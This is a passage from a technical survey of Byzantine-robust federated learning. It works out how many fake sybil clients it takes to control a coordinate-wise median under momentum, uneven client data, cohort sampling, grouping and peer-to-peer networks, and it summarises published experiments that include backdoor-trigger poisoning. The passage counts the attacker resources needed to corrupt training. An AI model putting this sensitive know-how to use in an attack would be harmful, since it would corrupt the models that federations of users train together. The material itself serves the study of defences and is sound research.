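In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) prove that momentum on the clients removes the part of the lasting error that comes from random batches, but not the part that comes from differences between clients' data. They tested the coordinate-wise median and three other rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 17 workers, four of them malicious (a sybil ratio of 0.31). The attacks included that of Baruch and colleagues. Momentum helped in every scenario with small batches and differing data, but the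 models still did worse than one trained on the honest workers alone. With larger batches, very different data and no attack, momentum made almost no difference because there was little random noise to remove.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, warn that momentum can even weaken robust aggregation when clients' data differ, because the clients' running averages can drift apart. Their method keeps the momentum on the server instead, which also suits devices that take part only occasionally. But the server then averages over time only after it has combined the updates. The honest values that go into a median are therefore as noisy as they would be without momentum, and it takes the same number of sybils to move the median by a given amount. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as resilient as the aggregation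 rule it uses.

Attackers can adapt to momentum as well. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) includes experiments against a trimmed mean in which both of the 2019 attacks are calculated from the honest workers' momentum vectors, at the strength that moves the output furthest. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) still builds on worker momentum, for a newer training algorithm called Muon, but tests it mainly with the geometric median, also called the spatial median. Of these recent studies, the one by Ruan and colleagues offers the most direct evidence on momentum with a coordinate-wise median.

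### Many small pushes

Small shifts in individual parameters can add up to a large shift across a whole model. If the sybils shift each of d parameters by bσ, the whole update shifts by a distance of bσ√d. The hospital model from the previous section has 4,225 parameters, so √d is 65. If the noise is normal and equally large on every parameter, five sybils against ten hospitals can shift each parameter by about 0.67σ and the whole update by about 44σ.

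Much of this is avoidable, because sybils that push many parameters at once stand out when the parameters are analyzed together. Suppose a model has a million parameters with independent noise, and each sybil's update lies 0.32σ above the honest mean on every one of them. Each value is unremarkable on its own, but along the diagonal direction, in which all parameters rise equally, the sybils lie 320σ from the honest mean, while honest updates typically lie within one or two σ. The coordinate-wise median misses this because it is computed separately for each parameter.

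Some estimators from high-dimensional statistics look for directions with suspiciously large variance and remove or down-weight the updates responsible. If the noise in the honest updates is limited in every direction, the error that malicious updates cause in these estimators doesn't grow with √d. Karimireddy and colleagues object that the computation these methods need in each round grows with the square of the number of parameters. They also doubt that better estimates of a mean necessarily produce better-trained models.

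### The theorem of Yin and colleagues

The main theorem of Yin and colleagues turns the bias of one round into a guarantee for a whole training run. Let N be the number of examples on each client, and let the loss be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at some minimum rate λ. The theorem requires that

$$\frac{s}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(1+nN\hat{L}D)}{h}} + 0.4748\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{N}} \;\le\; \frac12 - \epsilon$$

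for some positive ε. The first term is the corrupt fraction. In the second, D is the width of the region that contains the allowed parameters, and L̂ limits how fast gradients change within it. S, in the third, limits how skewed the gradients are. If the condition holds, then with high probability the distance between the trained model and the best one eventually falls to the order of

$$\frac{C_\epsilon V}{\lambda}\left(\frac{s}{n\sqrt{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(nN\hat{L}D)}{nN}} + \frac{S}{N}\right),$$

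where V is a bound on the standard deviation of the gradient for a single example, taken over all parameters together.

Only the term with s/n, the fraction of clients that are fake, comes directly from the attack. It shrinks when each client has more data, because the honest gradients then vary less. Adding honest clients reduces it only by lowering s/n, so the term doesn't shrink as the federation grows if the adversary adds enough fake identities to keep s/n constant.

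The multiplier is

$$C_\epsilon = \sqrt{2\pi}\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac12\left[\Phi^{-1}(1-\epsilon)\right]^2\right),$$

which is the slope of the normal quantile function Φ⁻¹ at 1 − ε. It is about 4 when ε is 1/6, 10 when ε is 0.05, 37 when ε is 0.01 and 300 when ε is 0.001. It grows without limit as the left side of the condition approaches one half, for the same reason that the bias curve steepens there. The theorem therefore guarantees very little just below an even split, even though the median has not yet broken down.

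The √d penalty enters through V, which grows like √d in the paper's linear regression example. The paper also proves that, in general, no algorithm can avoid an error of the order of s/(n√N) + √(d/(nN)). The attack term in this lower bound has no factor of √d, and the paper says that its own guarantee may not depend optimally on the number of parameters.

For large models, the second term of the condition is the bigger problem because it grows with the ratio of parameters to clients. With a million parameters, a thousand honest clients, 100 examples per client and L̂D equal to 1, that term is about 107. Even with no sybils and no skewness, meeting the condition would require about 90 million honest clients.

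The third term can also require many examples per client. For the regression example, the paper proves only that S is at most 480. At that value, each client would need more than 200,000 examples, although the actual skewness may be much lower.

The condition depends on the number of parameters, d, because of how the proof works. Clients reuse the same data in every round, so the current model depends on the data that will produce the next gradients, and the attackers may exploit that dependence. The proof therefore bounds the median's error for every model in the allowed region at once, and the number of models it has to cover grows exponentially with d. The bias curve describes one parameter in one round, so it needs no such condition.

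## Why fewer identities suffice when honest clients' data differ

The bias curve applies when honest clients draw their data from one source and differ only by chance. Real clients often hold different kinds of data, and then the median can differ substantially from the mean even without an attacker. If 60 honest clients send 0 for a parameter and 40 send 1, the mean is 0.4 but the median is 0. The median would still be 0 if each of the 40 clients had sent a value of 1,000.

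If 21 sybils also send 1, the median rises from 0 to 1, because 61 of the 121 values are then 1. These sybils can't push it past 1, and setting it to any chosen value would take 101 sybils. But if the 40 clients had sent 1,000, 21 sybils could have moved the median to 1,000 by sending the same value. Worker momentum doesn't help here, because these 40 clients send 1 every time.

Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues prove in *Coordinate-Wise Median in Byzantine Federated Learning* (2025) that two rules built on the median keep the output within the range of the honest clients' values. One rule requires fewer than a third of the clients to be Byzantine, and the other requires fewer than half. In the 60–40 example, the honest values range from 0 to 1, so the guarantee allows any output between them.

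This problem can affect every output of a classifier at once. Suppose ten clients train a simple digit classifier (logistic regression), and each holds images of only one digit. The update from the client with the sevens raises the weights that lead from bright pixels to the output "7", while the other nine updates lower them. The median therefore lowers them too, and the same happens for every other digit. All ten outputs fall together, and because the prediction depends only on how they compare with each other, the classifier learns very little. An average would keep whatever is specific to sevens. In runs without attackers, *FedRAD* (2021) found that uneven data slowed learning under every aggregation rule tested, but that plain averaging still performed well.

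*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes simple attacks that exploit these differences to defeat Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median.

### Measuring how much honest clients differ

To count sybils in general, we need a measure of heterogeneity. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use one called (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity. Let $L_i$ be the loss of honest client i and L the average loss of all h honest clients. The condition is that, for every setting θ of the model's parameters,

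$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\left\|\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L(\theta)\right\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\left\|\nabla L(\theta)\right\|^2.$$

The left side is the average squared distance between each honest client's gradient and the mean of those gradients. G limits how much the gradients can differ at the best model, where their mean is zero. B limits how fast the differences can grow as the model moves away from that point and the mean gradient gets larger.

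Much of the earlier theory set B to zero, so one fixed G had to cover every model. No such G exists even for least-squares regression. In a two-client example from the paper, one client's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0, so their disagreement grows without limit as θ does. With B² = 1, the condition holds even for G = 0.

The 60–40 example is similar if the 60 clients have no data that bears on the parameter and so always send 0, while the other 40 send some gradient g. The mean is 0.4g, and its square is 0.16g². The average squared distance from the mean is 0.24g², so B², the ratio of this distance to the squared mean, is 1.5.

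### The threshold

Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error on every problem that meets the (G,B) condition once the corrupt fraction reaches

$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

When B is zero, this is the familiar one half. Writing the corrupt fraction as s/(h + s) and solving for s gives the number of sybils:

$$s = \frac{h}{1+B^2}.$$

| B² | Corrupt fraction at the threshold | Sybils against 300 honest clients |
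|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 300 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 200 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 150 |
| 2 | 25% | 100 |
| 4 | 16.7% | 60 |
| 9 | 9.1% | 30 |

At B² = 2, one sybil for every three honest clients is enough.

When m honest clients send the same gradient and the rest send 0, 1 + B² equals h/m, so the formula gives a threshold of exactly m sybils. The adversary only has to match the number of clients with relevant data, because the others send 0. In the 60–40 example, that takes 40 sybils.

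This is a worst-case result, meaning that some problem with the given G and B defeats any algorithm, including ones far more sophisticated than a median. A particular federation may survive more sybils than this, but a particular rule may also fail with far fewer. The median, for example, already failed to reflect the 40 clients' data before any sybil joined.

### Two federations that look the same

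The proof constructs two situations that the server can't tell apart. Take 40 clients, of which 10 are sybils. Ten clients send gradients that pull the model towards a point z, ten send gradients that pull it equally hard towards 0, and the remaining 20 pull it only very weakly towards 0. Their losses are

$$\tfrac{a}{2}\|\theta - z\|^2, \qquad \tfrac{a}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2K}\|\theta\|^2,$$

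where a large K makes the loss of the 20 almost flat.

The best model for the honest clients is close to z if the ten pulling towards 0 are the sybils, and 0 if the ten pulling towards z are. The server receives the same gradients either way, so it has to produce the same model, which must be far from the best one in at least one case. Looking more closely at the updates doesn't help, because each sybil behaves exactly as an honest client with different data would.

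The maximum error depends on how far away z can be. As the 20 flat losses get flatter, the honest optimum moves closer to z and the honest clients disagree less there, so z can be further away without their disagreement exceeding G. However, flatter losses also increase the honest clients' disagreement elsewhere, relative to their mean gradient. With large gradients from ten honest clients and almost none from the other 20, B² has to be 2 for the losses to be arbitrarily flat. At that value, z can be arbitrarily far away, so the error has no limit. A smaller B² limits the flatness and therefore the error.

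Below the threshold, some error remains. If λ is the minimum curvature of the honest clients' average loss, the theorem says that no algorithm can guarantee a final loss closer to the best possible one than

$$\frac{G^2}{8\lambda}\cdot\frac{s}{h-(1+B^2)\,s}.$$

With 300 honest clients and B² = 2, increasing the number of sybils from 50 to 90 multiplies this bound by 9, and increasing it from 50 to 99 multiplies the bound by 99. If B were zero, the increase from 50 to 99 would multiply the bound by only about 2.5. If G is zero, the bound is zero, because honest clients agree at the best model and sybils have no lasting disagreement to exploit.

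*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar argument, in which the same aggregation result fits two problems with different solutions. Ruan and colleagues extend the lower bound to methods with momentum. They construct an aggregation rule that meets a standard definition of robustness but makes training minimise a function other than the honest clients' average loss.

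### A test with one digit per client

Allouah and colleagues also tested how many attackers it takes to make real training fail. They gave each of ten honest clients MNIST images of a single digit, added between one and nine attackers who sent gradients with the sign flipped, and trained a logistic regression model for 500 steps. The server used the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Krum or the geometric median, each preceded by a step called nearest-neighbour mixing.

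All four combinations failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients, though according to the paper's appendix, failure began before a quarter. Three attackers are 23% of the total and four are 29%, so the difference is about one attacker. Either way, the defences failed with far fewer than the ten attackers needed for a tie.

If the formula for the threshold explains this result, B² must have been around 2. But the experiment doesn't establish that, because B wasn't measured independently. The paper says that tight values of G and B are hard to find, since the condition has to hold for every possible model. Instead, it checks 101 models on a straight line between the trained model and one with every parameter set to 10,000, then chooses the pair of G and B that gives the smallest error bound. The search only covers values of B² up to (h − s)/s, the value at which the threshold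 would be reached, so it can't show that a federation has crossed the threshold.

Sign flipping is not always the most damaging attack, so a better one might have succeeded with fewer identities. But extreme differences in data don't always make training fail when a quarter of the clients are corrupt. In another of the paper's experiments, seven honest clients with a single data point each successfully trained a linear regression model alongside three attackers (30% of the clients), who tried four different attacks.

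### The robustness coefficient

The threshold limits every algorithm, but the median has a further weakness of its own. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, describe it with a number κ, the robustness coefficient. A rule F has coefficient κ if, for any set of updates x and any group of h clients that might be the honest ones,

$$\left\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}\right\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i}\left\|x_i-\bar{x}\right\|^2,$$

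where $\bar{x}$ is the group's mean and the sum runs over its members. In other words, κ limits the squared error of the rule as a multiple of the honest clients' variance.

No rule can have a κ below s/(h − s), which is close to zero when there are few sybils. The trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of this bound as long as the corrupt fraction is well below one half. For the median, κ isn't close to zero even when there are no sybils. In the 60–40 example, the median's squared error is 0.16 and the variance is 0.24, so κ must be at least 0.67. A 51–49 split raises this minimum to 0.96.

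For gradient descent with a rule of this kind, Allouah and colleagues prove that the average squared length of the honest gradient eventually falls to at most

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

provided that κB² is below 1. With one sybil per 100 honest clients and a small B, the best possible κ would keep this near G²/100. For the median it stays around G² or higher, so removing the last sybil barely improves the guarantee.

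The condition on κB² is even more restrictive. Since κ is about 1 or more for the median, the theorem applies only if B² is below 1, even when every client is honest. The median itself can fail above this limit. When m clients send the same nonzero gradient and the rest send 0, B² exceeds 1 exactly when those m clients are a minority, which is also when the median returns 0 and training stops.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

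*Fixing by Mixing* proposes a fix in which the server first replaces each update with the average of the n − s updates nearest to it, including the update itself, and then takes the median of these averages.

If 60 honest clients send 0, 40 send 1 and there are no sybils, averaging turns every update into 0.4, so the median is also 0.4. If 21 sybils then send 1, each 0 is averaged with the other 59 zeros and 40 of the ones, which gives 0.4. Each 1 is averaged with the other 60 ones and 39 of the zeros, which gives 0.61. The median is then 0.61. Without averaging it would be 1, so averaging reduces the error relative to the honest mean from 0.6 to 0.21.

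In general, mixing lowers the coefficient from κ to at most

$$\frac{8s}{h}\,(\kappa+1),$$

which does shrink to zero as the sybils disappear. However, like the trimmed mean, mixing requires the server to assume a limit on s. Mixing also takes more computation. Its cost grows with the square of the number of clients, while the median's grows in proportion to it.

The researchers tested mixing on MNIST with 13 honest clients and 4 attackers. Each client had a very uneven selection of digits. The table shows the best accuracy that the model reached during training:

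| Attack | Median | Median with mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch and colleagues' attack | 68.7% | 80.5% |
| Xie and colleagues' attack | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| False labels | 33.3% | 93.4% |
| Flipped signs | 28.0% | 85.1% |
| Copying an honest client | 64.0% | 97.4% |

Plain averaging without attackers reached 98.0%. In the last attack in the table, the attackers only give one honest client's data extra votes, without sending anything false.

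The guarantee in *Fixing by Mixing* holds when fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, but it assumes that B is zero, so it doesn't contradict the lower threshold. When B is larger, mixing still gives an error of the best possible order if there are few sybils, but the proof stops well short of the threshold. With 300 honest clients and B² = 2, the median with mixing meets the proof's condition, κB² < 1, only up to about 9 sybils, while the impossibility result begins at 100. The MNIST test with one digit per client suggests that mixing can work far outside the range of the proof.

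*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) narrows this gap with a rule related to centred clipping. For the same federation, the rule guarantees an error within a constant factor of the best possible with up to 23 sybils. The 1/(2 + B²) limit is unchanged.

### How large B is likely to be

Theory gives only a loose upper limit on B, and the true value for a given federation may be far lower. Gaucher and colleagues state that B² can be as high as 2(L/λ − 1), where L is the maximum curvature of the losses and λ is the minimum curvature of their average. If L/λ is 100, B² could be up to 198, which would put the threshold at about 5 sybils per 1,000 honest clients.

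Experiments that vary the data show the effect of heterogeneity without measuring B. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) compares several existing defences on CIFAR-10 at three levels of unevenness. Against two attackers, the best accuracy was 65.2% at the mildest level, 58.8% at the middle one and 45.7% at the most uneven. Against four, it was 55.6%, 34.0% and 18.0%. Doubling the number of attackers reduced accuracy much more when honest clients' data differed more.

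The best rule also depends on the task. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested a federation of six clients with differing data against two coordinated attackers. The typical prediction error was 84.0 with the trimmed mean, 37.3 with the median and 20.8 with Krum. But in the MNIST experiments with 4 attackers among 17 clients, Krum without mixing did worse than the median, and its accuracy was only 10.2% under the most damaging attack.

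In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) derive B from a statistical model instead of assuming a value. In their linear regression setting, B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of new examples each client uses per round. With enough data, κB² falls below 1 for any fixed κ, and the guarantee holds for any corrupt fraction below one half. But more data does not remove the lasting error, because κ still multiplies the differences between the clients' true models.

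Their result assumes that every client's inputs have the same variance in every direction. All the honest losses then have the same curvature, so the honest clients' gradients nearly agree when the model is far from all their optima. B only has to cover the random differences between samples, which more data reduces. The proof of the 1/(2 + B²) threshold instead relies on some clients' losses being steep and others' almost flat. That can happen when only some clients' data contain a feature, such as a drug that only a few hospitals prescribe. The other hospitals' losses are flat in that drug's parameter however many patients they add, so collecting more data of the same kind would not raise the number of sybils needed.

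## How sampling, grouping and network position change the count

The counts so far are based on a given number of honest clients, h. But the number of fake identities needed depends on how many honest updates enter a single median, which can be far fewer than the number of registered users. A server may draw 100 clients from a million, or average updates within groups before taking a median. In a network without a server, each device may take a median over updates from a handful of neighbours.

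### Drawing a cohort

In federations of phones, the server usually invites only a small random selection of clients to each round. This selection is the cohort, and the clients available at that moment are the pool. If the pool holds N identities, S of them sybils, and the server draws k at random, the number of sybils in the cohort, X, has a hypergeometric distribution:

$$\Pr(X = x) = \frac{\binom{S}{x}\binom{N-S}{k-x}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

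When the pool is much larger than the cohort, only the sybils' share of the pool, p = S/N, matters. X then behaves like the number of heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

An adversary with 30% of the pool could not control a median over the whole pool. In a cohort of ten, it gets three places on average, but five or more in 15% of rounds. Five are enough if the server takes the midpoint of the two middle values. A strict majority requires at least six, which the adversary gets in 4.7% of rounds.

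| Sybil share of pool | Cohort | Half or more, per round | Half or more, at least once in 50 rounds | Strict majority, per round | Strict majority, at least once in 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 15.0% | 99.97% | 4.7% | 91% |
| 30% | 100 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 0.0009% | 0.05% |
| 40% | 10 | 36.7% | over 99.99% | 16.6% | 99.99% |
| 40% | 100 | 2.7% | 75% | 1.7% | 57% |

A cohort of nine is safer than a cohort of ten under the midpoint rule, because nine clients can't split evenly. If sybils make up 30% of the pool, they get five or more of the nine places in 9.9% of rounds.

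If the adversary knows the cohort size, it can also tell whether it has a majority before sending anything, because it sees how many of its own identities the server has invited. Its sybils can send ordinary-looking updates until they have a majority, then replace every parameter of the model in that round. Later rounds may repair the damage, but not if the attack comes near the end of training.

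Random sampling can also help the adversary when its sybils don't make up a majority of the cohort. If honest values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, three sybils in a cohort of ten can push the median by 0.56σ on average, and four can push it by 0.95σ. In a fifth of rounds, the adversary gets exactly four.

The adversary doesn't choose the cohort, so it can't rely on 51 identities to capture a cohort of 100. It has to fill a share of the whole client pool. With 100,000 honest clients available, a 30% share takes about 43,000 sybils, whatever the cohort size. Smaller cohorts only make it more common for sybils to be overrepresented by chance. With cohorts of ten, even a 10% share (about 11,000 sybils) gives the adversary at least half the places in about one round out of 600.

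A dishonest server is an exception because it already controls the model and doesn't need to beat the median. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, consider a server that fills the cohort with sybils on purpose. The danger in their setting is to privacy, because the server can use the sybils to uncover honest clients' past updates.

### How large a cohort has to be

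Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, work out how many clients a server must draw to keep an honest majority in every one of T rounds, with a probability of failure of at most ε. With p as the Byzantine share of all clients, their sufficient cohort size simplifies to

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/\varepsilon)}{-\tfrac12 \ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)} \right\rceil + 2.$$

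For 500 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, this gives:

| Sybil share of pool | Sufficient cohort |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26 |
| 20% | 57 |
| 30% | 143 |
| 40% | 601 |
| 45% | about 2,430 |

The number of rounds affects the required cohort size much less than the sybils' share does. Running ten times as many rounds adds about 5 clients to the cohort when the share is 10% and about 113 when it is 40%. If the formula gives a cohort larger than the total number of clients, the server has to invite everyone.

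The formula gives a conservative cohort size. In one experiment, 30 of 150 clients were malicious and a model was trained to recognize handwritten characters over 500 rounds. Training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round, about half of the 57 that the formula recommends. The exact hypergeometric odds fit this result better. With cohorts of 30, the chance that attackers fill half the places in any of the 500 rounds is about 1.3%, and with cohorts of 20 it is about 43%. The server in this experiment used a trimmed mean with nearest-neighbour mixing, but the odds of drawing that many attackers don't depend on the aggregation rule.

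Some rules, such as the trimmed mean, need a preset limit on the number of attackers in each cohort, and sampling also forces the server to set that limit high. With 15 malicious clients out of 150 and a cohort of 26, Allouah and colleagues set the limit at 11. The server therefore had to plan for 42% of the cohort being malicious, although only 10% of all clients were malicious.

Sampling also weakens worker momentum, because in a large federation the server may select the same phone only a few times. Clients can instead take more training steps within each round, which also averages out some of the noise. In the experiments, increasing the number of steps from 5 to 35 improved accuracy under the stronger attacks.

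### Always-online sybils

Registered phones are not in the pool all the time. A phone may take part only while it is idle and charging, whereas a program that runs fake clients on a rented server can keep them available all day. If each of H honest clients is available for a fraction a of the time, the sybils' share of the pool is

$$p = \frac{S}{S + aH}.$$

Suppose a million people have registered and each phone is available 5% of the time (an illustrative figure). About 50,000 honest phones are in the pool at once, so 50,000 sybils that are always available make up half the pool, even though they are less than 5% of registered identities. Each sybil counts as much as 20 registered phones. If fewer phones charge in the afternoon than at night, the adversary can wait for the afternoon, when it needs fewer sybils.

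Honest clients may also drop out after the server has invited them. Suppose a server allows for this by inviting 130 clients and using the first 100 replies. If 30% of the pool are sybils, it invites 39 of them on average, and they can all reply immediately because they have no training to do. Their average share of the updates rises from 30% to 39%, and the chance that they supply at least half rises from 0.002% to over 2%.

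Takagi and Hasegawa describe a type of private training in which the server chooses each cohort partly by how often clients have taken part before, to limit what the model reveals about any one client. Limiting how often each client takes part could also stop always-online sybils from taking more than their share of turns, but the limit would have to be strict. A server that runs 100 rounds a day with 100 clients each fills 10,000 places. With 100,000 identities in the pool, few would be chosen twice in a day, so a limit of one turn a day would change almost nothing.

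### Medians of groups

The server also needs to see individual updates to compute a median, and many federations hide them. Under secure aggregation, clients mask their updates with random values that cancel when the server sums the updates. The server learns only the total, so it cannot take a median.

Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo (2021), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering*, propose a compromise in which the server splits the clients into random groups, learns only the average of each group, and applies a robust rule such as the median to those averages. Larger groups hide each client better, but they also let each sybil spoil more honest updates, because one sybil can move its group's average arbitrarily far.

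Suppose n clients form groups of b. In the worst case every sybil is in a different group, and s sybils spoil s of the n/b groups. They have half of the groups once s = n/(2b), which is a corrupt fraction of

$$\frac{1}{2b}.$$

If the server assigns clients at random, some sybils share a group and waste their votes. A group contains no sybil with probability (1 − p)^b, where p is now the sybils' share of the clients in the round. With many groups, the clean ones stay in the majority as long as this is above one half, so the threshold is

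$$p = 1 - 2^{-1/b}, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{s}{h} = 2^{1/b} - 1.$$

| Group size | Worst-case threshold | Random threshold | Sybils per 1,000 honest clients, worst case | Sybils per 1,000 honest clients, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 25% | 29.3% | 333 | 414 |
| 3 | 16.7% | 20.6% | 200 | 260 |
| 5 | 10% | 12.9% | 111 | 149 |
| 10 | 5% | 6.7% | 53 | 72 |
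| 20 | 2.5% | 3.4% | 26 | 35 |

For large groups, random assignment raises the threshold by a factor of only about 1.4. An adversary may be able to create the worst case if it can predict the groups, for example because the server forms them in order of registration.

Chance matters again when there are few groups. Suppose 95 honest clients and 5 sybils are randomly split into ten groups of ten each round. In about a third of rounds, the sybils land in five different groups. They then control half of the group averages, which lets them set the median under the midpoint rule.

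The risks from sampling and grouping combine. If sybils make up 5% of a large pool and the server splits a sample of 100 clients into ten groups, then in 37% of rounds at least half of the groups contain a sybil. Without grouping, sybils would almost never make up half of the 100 sampled clients.

Velicheti and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 with 60 clients, 12 of which trained on false labels. With groups of three and a trimmed mean, the model did as well as without an attack. Larger groups reduced accuracy, and eventually training diverged. They explain the result for groups of three by dividing the 40 updates their trimmed mean would discard by three, which gives a tolerance of 13 attackers. That figure is too high because a trimmed mean needs an honest majority. It can tolerate fewer than 30 attackers among 60 clients, or fewer than 10 with groups of three, and the 12 attackers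 could have spoiled 12 of the 20 groups. The model probably stayed accurate because false labels are a mild attack, and two honest clients in the same group dilute them further.

The same paper suggests regrouping the clients several times per round and averaging the results, so that honest clients who shared a group with an attacker get another chance. With a median, this can make an attack more likely to succeed. If five sybils among 100 clients have a one-in-three chance of capturing each random grouping, they have an 87% chance of capturing at least one in five groupings, and a single unlimited value from a captured grouping is enough to control the final average. Regrouping also shows the server more overlapping averages, from which it may be able to work out individual updates.

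### What bucketing gains

Some servers average clients' updates in random groups even though they can see each update individually. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* proposes this to handle differences between honest clients' data.

In the earlier example, 60 honest clients send 0 and 40 send 1, so the median is 0 and the mean is 0.4. If the server puts these clients in random pairs, about 36% of the pairs average 0, 48% average 0.5 and 16% average 1, so the median of the pair averages is 0.5. With groups of five, the median of the group averages is typically 0.4, the same as the mean.

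Pairing also helps here when there are few sybils. The 21 sybils that could move the plain median to 1 now spoil about a third of the averages, and can typically pull the result down to 0 but not up to 1. But setting the median outright now takes only about 42 sybils, down from 101.

The gain from grouping depends on honest clients having different data. If their values differ only by chance, grouping helps even an adversary with few sybils. Averaging b values reduces the noise by a factor of √b, but it makes the corrupt share of the inputs nearly b times as large, so a small shift in the median grows by a factor of roughly √b. Ten sybils per 100 honest clients can shift a plain median by 0.13σ and a median of pairs by 0.19σ.

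On handwritten digits with very unequal classes and no attackers, pairing raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6%, close to plain averaging's 98.7%. In another test, where 5 of 25 clients copied one honest client's updates, pairing raised accuracy from 64.3% to 78.6%, well below plain averaging's 92.7% without pairing.

Those five attackers could spoil at most 5 of 13 buckets when the server paired clients. With buckets of three, there would have been only nine buckets, and the five attackers could have spoiled a majority. The paper's theory recommends the largest bucket size that the rule can tolerate for the expected share of attackers. This is sensible when the share is known, but it leaves no safety margin. A server that expects 5% attackers and averages nine or ten clients per bucket can tolerate almost no additional fake identities.

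Allouah and colleagues add in *Fixing by Mixing* that bucketing is not guaranteed to reduce the differences between clients in any particular round, because similar clients may land in the same bucket. An adversary that knew the buckets and the honest updates could attack only in rounds when this happened. Sybils that see only the global model would find those rounds harder to recognise.

### Majorities among neighbours

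Peer-to-peer training has no server. Each device, or node, trains a model, sends it to its neighbours in the network, and combines the models it receives with its own. If a node combines them using a median, the number of sybils needed to control the result depends on how many honest neighbours it has, not on the size of the network. A node with four honest neighbours has five honest values, including its own, so six sybil neighbours can set its median.

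A captured node trains the adversary's model a little more and passes it on to its neighbours, but capturing one node doesn't capture the whole network. The adversary can also connect one sybil to several honest nodes, so it needs fewer identities than connections.

In *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023) measure sybil attacks by attack edge density, φ, the average number of links to sybils per honest node. Their simulated network had 99 honest nodes, and no node could have more than eight links. At φ = 1, the adversary needs 99 links, which requires at least 13 sybils. At φ = 4, it needs 396 links and at least 50 sybils. Sybils can then be only about a third of all nodes, but a node with four sybil neighbours and three honest ones has as many sybil models as honest ones, counting its own.

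The researchers compared several rules on clothing images, with sybils that trained either on swapped labels or on images with a hidden pattern that triggers a wrong answer. The median resisted at φ = 1. At φ = 4, most rules failed, and only two methods, both of which look for suspiciously similar models, seemed unaffected. The sybils only trained on bad data and did not calculate the values that would move a median furthest, so the median's success at φ = 1 is weak evidence that it would survive a more careful attacker with the same links.

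Werthenbach and Pouwelse's own method, SybilWall, was one of the two that succeeded. Nodes pass on signed records of the models that other nodes have sent, so a node with only one sybil neighbour can still notice that the neighbour's model resembles that of a sybil elsewhere in the network. The node then gives similar models less weight. Against the hidden-pattern attack, adding sybils made the adversary less successful, because each one made the others easier to detect. Werthenbach and Pouwelse acknowledge that an adversary might avoid detection by adding noise to parameters that don't matter, and that SybilWall does not stop a lone attacker. Taking a median over the half of the models with the best scores made the attacks less successful but also lowered accuracy somewhat.

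Two more recent designs avoid neighbourhood majorities by letting every node's value count everywhere. In the peer-to-peer version of Cambus and colleagues' median algorithm, each client broadcasts its update to all the others, and the clients repeat the exchange until they nearly agree. The algorithm tolerates fewer than a third of clients being Byzantine, which means fewer than one sybil for every two honest clients. The limit is lower than with a server because sybils can send different updates to different clients.

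For example, suppose four honest clients hold the value 1 and four hold 3. One sybil sends 1 only to the first group, and another sends 3 only to the second. Each honest client now has a five-to-four majority for its own value, so taking a plain median leaves that value unchanged and the two groups never agree. Cambus and colleagues use a similar example to rule out one of their own algorithms in networks without a server.

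Broadcasting everything to everyone takes a lot of communication in large networks. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) instead finds an approximate median by asking all participants yes-or-no questions. The first is whether a participant's value is at most the midpoint of the allowed range. The number of yes answers shows which half contains the median, and the next question splits that half. For values between −1 and 1 and a precision of 0.001, this takes 11 questions per parameter. Small random committees add up the answers under encryption-like protection and reveal only the totals, with a little noise added for privacy.

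Each participant therefore keeps one vote per question, and the method hides individual values without group averages. Touat and colleagues tested it with up to a million participants. It requires that fewer than a quarter of them be Byzantine, which means fewer than 333 sybils per 1,000 honest participants, compared with about 72 for a median of random groups of ten. This limit comes from the committees and the cryptography, not from the median. The method also assumes that public keys authenticate every participant, but a valid key doesn't show that its owner has only one.

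## Experiments that add fake clients to a federation

The formulas give the number of fake identities that could control a median, but not how much those identities would degrade a trained model. A few groups of researchers have measured this by adding fake clients to simulated federations.

### Ten clients with one digit each

In 2020, Fung and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding MNIST images of a single digit. They added up to nine sybils. In one attack, every sybil held the same images of ones, labeled "7". In the other, the sybils held images of all digits, each with a white pixel in the bottom-right corner and the label "7", so that the trained model would classify any image with that pixel as a seven.

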